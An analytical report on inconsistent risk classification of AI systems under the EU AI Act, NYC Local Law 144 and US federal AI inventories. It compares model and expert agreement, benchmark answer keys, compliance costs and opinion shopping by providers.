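Deference can still improve accuracy if the other experts know more. An expert who learns from a colleague's comment that a hiring tool profiles applicants has a good reason to change a "not high-risk" answer, but one who changes it only because four others disagreed adds no evidence. The final level of consensus doesn't show why people changed their answers, so the organiser should also report the first-round answers and ask people for their reasons.

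A Delphi panel would also have avoided one weakness in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6. The organiser would have asked all 16 employees to reconsider, not only five, and would not have revealed which answer the company preferred.

### Five models and two reviewers

Language models make it practical to rate thousands of systems more than once. In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe used a version of GPT-4o with web search to collect and summarise 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups. Five models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large) then classified each use, following the same instructions, and the institute used the most common label.

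Two human reviewers checked the labels separately. If either disagreed with the models, the reviewers discussed the case and chose the class they considered most reasonable. Each startup received the class of its riskiest use. The reviewers left 69 startups unclassified and found 142 of the other 559 (25%) to be high-risk.

| Final class | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency duties | Models: low-risk | Total |
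|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk** | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| **Transparency duties** | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| **Low-risk** | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| **Total** | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The models' label matched the final class for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. The totals in the table imply chance agreement of 34.6%, so Cohen's kappa is

(0.896 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 0.84

If the only question is whether a startup is high-risk, kappa is 0.77.

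These would be excellent results for independent raters, but the reviewers saw the models' labels before giving their own. People tend to accept an answer they are checking more often than they would have produced it themselves, so 0.84 overstates how well the models and reviewers would have agreed independently. The institute had also refined the models' instructions when it noticed repeated mistakes. It does not report how often the two reviewers agreed before their discussions, which would have been more useful for judging human reliability.

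The reviewers overturned 55 of the 197 high-risk labels (28%) but did not raise any of the other 362 startups to high-risk. The models may have applied the high-risk label too often and missed no high-risk startups. The reviewers may also have examined high-risk labels more closely, or accepted lower ones too readily. The institute could find out by having reviewers classify a random sample of startups without seeing the models' labels.

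Classifying each startup by its riskiest use may also have inflated the number of false alarms. The startups had about four uses each. If the models wrongly labeled 5% of harmless uses high-risk, and these errors were independent, the models would mislabel 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of startups with four harmless uses. Reviewers removed the high-risk label from nearly the same share of low-risk startups, 18% (49 of 270), so a fairly small error rate for single uses could explain most of the corrections.

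The corrections matter for policy because the models classified 35% of the startups as high-risk, while the reviewers classified 25% as high-risk. Both figures are well above the Commission's original estimate, though startups are not a random sample of AI systems. Neither figure accounts for the Article 6(3) filter, which might have exempted some of the 142 startups. The institute did not apply the filter because official guidance was still missing.

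### Models compared with legal experts

Marino and colleagues kept the human and machine ratings separate. They gave ten models the excerpts that the legal experts had scored and compared each model's answers with the experts' median score. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives small differences little weight. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference.

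The weighted kappa ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

Gemini's 0.863 measures its agreement with the experts' median score, which is more stable than an individual score. Comparing it with the experts' alpha of 0.651 therefore doesn't show that the model agrees with lawyers better than they agree with each other. For example, the experts scored the credit scoring system 1, 5 and 5, so a model that answered 5 would match the median perfectly although one expert strongly disagreed. A fairer test would compare the model with two of the experts and then compare the third expert with the same two.

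The documents may also have been easier to rate than real ones. GPT-4.1 mini wrote all 120 excerpts, following instructions about whether and how the system should break the rules. The experts found most of them plausible, but a real provider might not know about a weakness, or would have an incentive to hide it.

Some models had a consistent bias. o3 mini gave a higher compliance score than the median expert on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 2%. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank, but its scores matched the experts' less well on every other measure. The models in appliedAI's study were too strict, classifying too many startups as high-risk. A regulator would therefore need to test each model on each task before correcting for leniency or strictness.

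### Benchmarks and their answer keys

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues tested the choice of risk tier directly. They had one model write 339 short scenarios, each designed to fit one of four tiers. A medium-sized Mistral model, which could look up articles of the Act, then classified them. In the results below, precision is the share of the Mistral model's labels for a tier that matched the answer key, and recall is the share of the tier's scenarios that it found. F1 combines the two.

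| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model did well on the tiers that the Act defines in detail, but it classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios correctly. Similarly, human raters agree more about uses that the Act names.

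But some of these mistakes may be in the answer key. Davvetas and colleagues based the limited-risk tier partly on Article 10, although that article sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They also note that one of their high-risk scenarios, a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, might be prohibited. Legal experts have not yet validated the labels. Because one model wrote the scenarios and another classified them, a high score could partly mean that both models simplify the law in the same way.

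*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the consultancy regenold, between five purpose-built assistants and three general systems. The benchmark had 110 open questions about the AI Act, including questions about classification, and experts wrote the answer key. The best systems met every criterion on about 90% of the questions and the weakest on about 63%. GPT-5.5 with a basic tool for searching the Act scored 89%, about the same as the best specialised assistants.

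In a harder version, the systems answered after reading a long conversation, and a user then warned that the answer might contain invented claims. Virgolin and colleagues scored the second answer. GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89% to about 85%, while a weaker system rose from 71% to 77%. Being challenged seems to have helped a system that was often wrong and hurt one that was usually right. Discussion among experts also risks making a usually correct rater less accurate.

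The tested systems often failed the same questions. One asked whether an AI system that structures information or removes duplicates for an Annex III use is high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no", but the tested systems tended to answer "not necessarily", and the judge (another language model) failed them in 45 of 48 judgements. The judge assessed eight systems on two versions of the test, three times each, so the 48 judgements are not independent.

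The systems' answer also seems better than the official one. A tool that removes duplicates usually performs a narrow procedural task, but it is still high-risk if it profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that failures on this question may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. When several systems give the same answer and it differs from the official one, someone has to check the law before deciding which is wrong.

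### Why models make the same mistakes

When asked for the Act's risk categories in another competition question, many systems listed "limited risk" without explaining that the Act has no such legal category, and they failed 33 of 48 judgements. The term is a common simplification in public explanations of the Act, including the Commission's four-level pyramid, and models trained on those explanations would naturally repeat it.

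Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on text that other models wrote. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

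Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of voting. If five models are each right about 90% of systems and make independent errors, their majority will be right about 99%. If instead 8% of systems have a feature that misleads all five models, and the models' other errors are independent, the majority can be right about at most 92%, even though each model is still right about 90%. Any two models would still agree on about 96% of systems, so a regulator who looked only at their agreement would be far too confident.

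In appliedAI's study, all five models also read the same summaries, which GPT-4o wrote. If a summary left out that a product ranks job applicants, every model had to classify the product without that fact, however differently the companies had trained them. The reviewers could catch the omission only if they looked beyond the summary.

Models whose training ended before July 2026 will all have learned the old definition of "safety component", but a user can easily prevent this shared error by giving them the new text. A misreading that appears throughout legal commentary, or a gap in the product description, is harder to correct, and adding a sixth model would probably do little about either. An engineer who has read the full technical documentation would be a more useful second rater, even if less accurate than the models overall, because the engineer is likely to make different mistakes.

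## What inconsistent classification costs

Whether a second rater is worth paying for depends on how much harm a wrong or inconsistent tier does, and the three views differ on this. People who want clearer rules think better drafting can prevent most of the harm. People who trust institutions expect officials to correct the errors that matter. Critics of tiers think the harm is inherent in them, because a slight difference in judgement determines whether a whole set of duties applies.

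If two companies sell nearly identical CV highlighters, and one company's lawyer classifies the product as high-risk while the other's doesn't, the first company pays for compliance and its rival undercuts it. Job applicants also get different protection depending on which product an employer bought. If the highlighter is high-risk under the law, the second company is selling it without the required safeguards. If it isn't, the first company is spending money for little benefit and may drop the product. Either way, a regulator will count one high-risk product in this market when the correct number is two or zero.

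### How far the law reaches

Disputed classifications also affect how much of the economy a law covers. In appliedAI's 2023 sample, the high-risk share ranges from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear systems are classified. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification at another 2–5%.

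The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees use AI, and assumes that a third of these, or 74,250, also develop it. The table applies different high-risk shares to these figures, with the same share for systems, developers and investment, and uses the upper cost estimate of 10%.

| High-risk share | Where the share comes from | Developers covered | Maximum cost, as a share of all AI investment |
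|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Commission, low | 3,700 | 0.5% |
| 15% | Commission, high | 11,100 | 1.5% |
| 18% | appliedAI, no unclear system is high-risk | 13,400 | 1.8% |
| 58% | appliedAI, every unclear system is high-risk | 43,100 | 5.8% |

appliedAI's sample does not represent the market, and the Article 6(3) filter could lower both ends of its range. The table is a test of how sensitive the totals are, not a forecast. But moving the unclear systems from one class to the other more than triples the number of companies covered. The Commission was still using its 5–15% estimate in November 2025.

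### What a high-risk label costs a small firm

The most detailed cost estimates come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A large part of the cost is a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. The study estimates that a firm with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product to market if it has no such system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it already has one.

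The study divides the costs into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of employees:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees / 100)

For firms without a quality management system, the fixed cost is €167,100 to €235,625. A firm with five employees would therefore pay about €172,000 to €244,000, or roughly eight times as much per employee as the firm with 50. These figures probably overstate the burden on the smallest firms, because the final Act lets them use a simplified quality system. The Commission proposed in 2025 to extend that option to all small and medium-sized firms.

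Most of the figures come from one health software expert at Philips, who based them on experience with medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic. The study also assumes the firm has an outside audit, which most Annex III systems don't need. Without the outside audits and reviews, the cost for the 50-person firm falls to about €156,000–€231,000.

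The official figures are much lower. The 2025 staff document puts the maximum cost at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The Commission took these figures from its 2021 impact assessment, and the document says that no reliable calculations of compliance costs exist yet.

| Estimate for one high-risk product | Cost |
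|---|---|
| 50-person firm without a quality system, first year | €216,000–319,000 |
| The same firm without outside audits and reviews | €156,000–231,000 |
| 50-person firm with a quality system, first year | €159,000–202,000 |
| The same firm without the €62,400 for oversight staff | €97,000–140,000 |
| Company that follows standard business procedures | Up to about €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for some |

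Much of the gap depends on what counts as a cost of the law. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the policy analyst Ben Mueller included the quality management system in a higher estimate of the Act's cost. Commission staff called that "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have one. That can't explain the whole gap, because the 2021 study's estimate for firms with a quality system is still far above €10,000. That estimate includes €62,400 a year for an employee to oversee the system, although, according to the study, such firms already pay this.

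The cost of compliance affects how cautious a provider should be. Suppose the high-risk duties would prevent €100,000 of harm from a product that is truly risky. If they cost €10,000, complying makes sense for society whenever the chance that the product is risky exceeds 10%, but if they cost €150,000, complying never makes sense for society. The provider pays for compliance, while job applicants or patients suffer most of the harm, so a company that considers only its own money will comply less often than it should.

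Some firms may avoid having to classify a product by not making it. A few interviewees in the 2021 study said they might stay out of regulated AI altogether. Uncertainty about the law's scope was the most common difficulty in a Commission survey of small and medium-sized firms, at 30%. appliedAI concluded that unclear classification slows investment. This evidence comes mostly from companies with an interest in lighter rules, and nobody has counted the products that companies abandoned because they could not tell which tier applied.

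### Choosing among advisers

When lawyers disagree about whether a system is high-risk, a provider can pick the opinion it prefers. Suppose each lawyer independently has a 60% chance of calling the system high-risk. The chance that three lawyers all do so is 0.6³ = 21.6%, so a provider that asks three has a 78.4% chance of getting at least one opinion that the system is not high-risk, compared with 40% if it asks only one.

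Real advisers read the same guidelines and commentary, so their opinions are correlated. One simple model is that with probability r they all follow a shared interpretation and give the same answer, and otherwise they judge independently. The chance of at least one favourable opinion from n advisers is then

0.4 × r + (1 − 0.6ⁿ) × (1 − r)

and r is also the correlation between any two advisers' answers.

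| Advisers asked | Independent (r = 0) | Partly correlated (r = 0.5) | Identical (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 40% |

If advisers' opinions have a correlation of 0.5, asking three advisers instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one favourable opinion from 40% to 59%. If the advisers always agree, asking more of them doesn't raise the chance. Shared guidelines therefore make it harder to shop for an opinion, even if they are wrong.

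Asking several advisers is harmless if the provider doesn't choose among their answers. A provider that always follows the majority of three independent advisers will conclude "not high-risk" 35% of the time, slightly less often than with one adviser. The trouble comes from the rule a provider uses to choose. Two providers could sell the same product and consult the same three lawyers, but one that complies only if all three say "high-risk" will comply 22% of the time, while one that complies if any of them says "high-risk" will comply 94% of the time.

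Shopping for a favourable opinion is much less useful when the law is clear. If each adviser has a 95% chance of calling a system high-risk, a provider who asks three has only a 14% chance of finding at least one who disagrees. Shopping is also risky, because deliberate misclassification can lead to a fine. But the Act requires a provider to document its assessment, not to disclose the opinions it rejected, so an official may see only the favourable one. Language models make repeated opinions almost free, although the same model will usually give the same answer unless the provider changes the description of its product. How often providers do any of this is unknown.

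### New York employers decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows what can happen when organisations decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use the tools.

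The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same software can therefore be covered at one employer, which treats its score as the main criterion, but not at another, which says the score is one factor among several. An outsider can't easily check how much weight an employer gives the score.

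In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice. The researchers also contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Those 23 employers may have been right. Some may not have used automated tools, and firms outside the law may have been more willing to answer. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice, including that the employer has no tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding an audit. They call this result "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the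 law, because outsiders don't know how many employers the law covers.

This is the clearest case of a classification rule making a regulator's statistics unreliable. If the 18 employers that complied with the audit rule were the only ones in the sample of 391 with tools that the law covers, the compliance rate would be 100%, but if half of the sample had such tools, it would be about 9%.

The published audits may also make the tools look better than they are. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail, and several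 had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Publishing a bad result could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which gives an employer a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

If that happens often, the employers that exempt themselves are the ones whose tools most need scrutiny. Random disagreement would do less harm because it would exempt good and bad tools alike. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because no one has compared the tools of employers that published audits with those of employers that did not.

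New York also has examples of excessive caution. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers were retreating from such tools. This helped applicants only if the human recruiters who replaced the tools were less biased, which the law does not measure.

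Later work found more audits but the same problem. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap does not measure non-compliance, and the city has no central register that would help explain it.

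In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city enforced the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city's enforcement agency had missed. The agency had found one. If each instance was at a different company, the two groups of officials disagreed about more than half of the companies. The auditors found only potential violations, so their findings don't establish which group was right, but a gap of 17 to 1 is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

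DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. An employer that wrongly decided it was exempt was therefore especially hard to catch.

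### High-impact AI in US agencies

US federal agencies also classify their own AI systems, in inventories they publish each year. They label some uses "high-impact" and must either follow minimum risk management practices for those uses or stop them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the process, defines high-impact uses as those with significant effects on people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* adds that the AI's output must be a "principal basis" for a decision or action.

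The agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and labelled 12% of them high-impact. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses overall but very few high-impact ones. NASA labelled one of its 425 uses high-impact.

These differences may reflect the agencies' different work rather than disagreement about the definition. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and decides on benefits, while NASA says that most of its systems are still in research. Comparing similar systems would be a better test, but the inventories allow only a rough comparison. Chatbots and text summarisers appear among both high-impact and other uses. Veterans Affairs, for example, labelled a clinical data summariser and a call-centre voice bot as high-impact. A tool that summarises medical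 records could reasonably get a stricter label than one that summarises public comments. Some entries are too vague to compare. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found one FBI tool whose output was listed in the inventory only as "text".

The evidence that agencies use different procedures is stronger. Another FedScoop report found that most agencies said they followed OMB's definition but that some took much more elaborate steps than others to apply it. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. That is 20% of the 555 uses that they either labeled high-impact or ruled out in this way. Coincidentally, the Commission assumed that at most 20% of potentially high-risk systems could use the Article 6(3) filter, but it gave no evidence for that figure.

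Many of the agencies justified these exemptions by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for the Brookings Institution, called this test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Agencies would probably agree more often under Friedler's test, but it would also cover many tools with little influence on decisions.

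Some agencies removed the high-impact label from AI uses around April 2026, the deadline for bringing high-impact uses into compliance or stopping them. They may have been correcting mistakes, or the approaching duties may have encouraged them to interpret the label more leniently. The inventories do not show which, but the timing is a reason to be careful with labels that organisations give themselves before the duties apply, as providers are now doing under the AI Act.

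The totals are also hard to compare over time. For 2024, FedScoop puts the share of uses that affected rights or safety at roughly 16%, while the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, an official summary, puts it at about 13%. The government then replaced those categories with "high-impact", and FedScoop noted that it was unclear how many uses would fall under both. NASA's reported uses also rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency changed what it reported. Without NASA, the high-impact share for 2025 would be about 14% instead of 12%. NASA's reporting therefore accounts for nearly half of the apparent fall from 16%, and the fall is not evidence that government AI became safer.

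### Is the harm small?

Inconsistent classification could do harm even though most systems are easy to classify, because the unclear cases include many of the systems the law may have been written for. appliedAI could classify 60% of its business systems, and the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 89% of startups, but the clear cases were mostly harmless systems that nobody would think of regulating. Of the startups that were either high-risk or unclear, a third were unclear. In the 2023 business sample, the share was more than two-thirds.

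An average across many systems is also a poor guide to capability thresholds, because only a few models are near them and one error could matter a great deal. If the fivefold rise in epidemic risk that biosecurity experts forecast in 2025 is roughly right, wrongly rating one model as safe could do more harm than misclassifying many office tools.

Firms would protect the public by choosing the higher risk class when in doubt, but the evidence that they generally do so is weak. appliedAI expected it, and a few New York employers did it. However, most of the New York employers that replied said they were exempt, and US agencies decided against applying the label 110 times. Neither record shows how many of those decisions were wrong. Where firms are cautious, they pay for unnecessary compliance on harmless products, which small companies can least afford.

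The claim that authorities will correct errors has the least support so far. European authorities cannot yet use their power to reclassify systems, and New York's agency missed most of what the state's auditors found. Europe may do better because its authorities can demand documents and consult a register of systems whose providers used the filter to exempt them, whereas New York's law relies on complaints and gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The register is incomplete, but it gives authorities a list of systems to check, which is more than New York's agency ever had. The Commission estimated that each entry takes a provider two and a half hours and costs €100.
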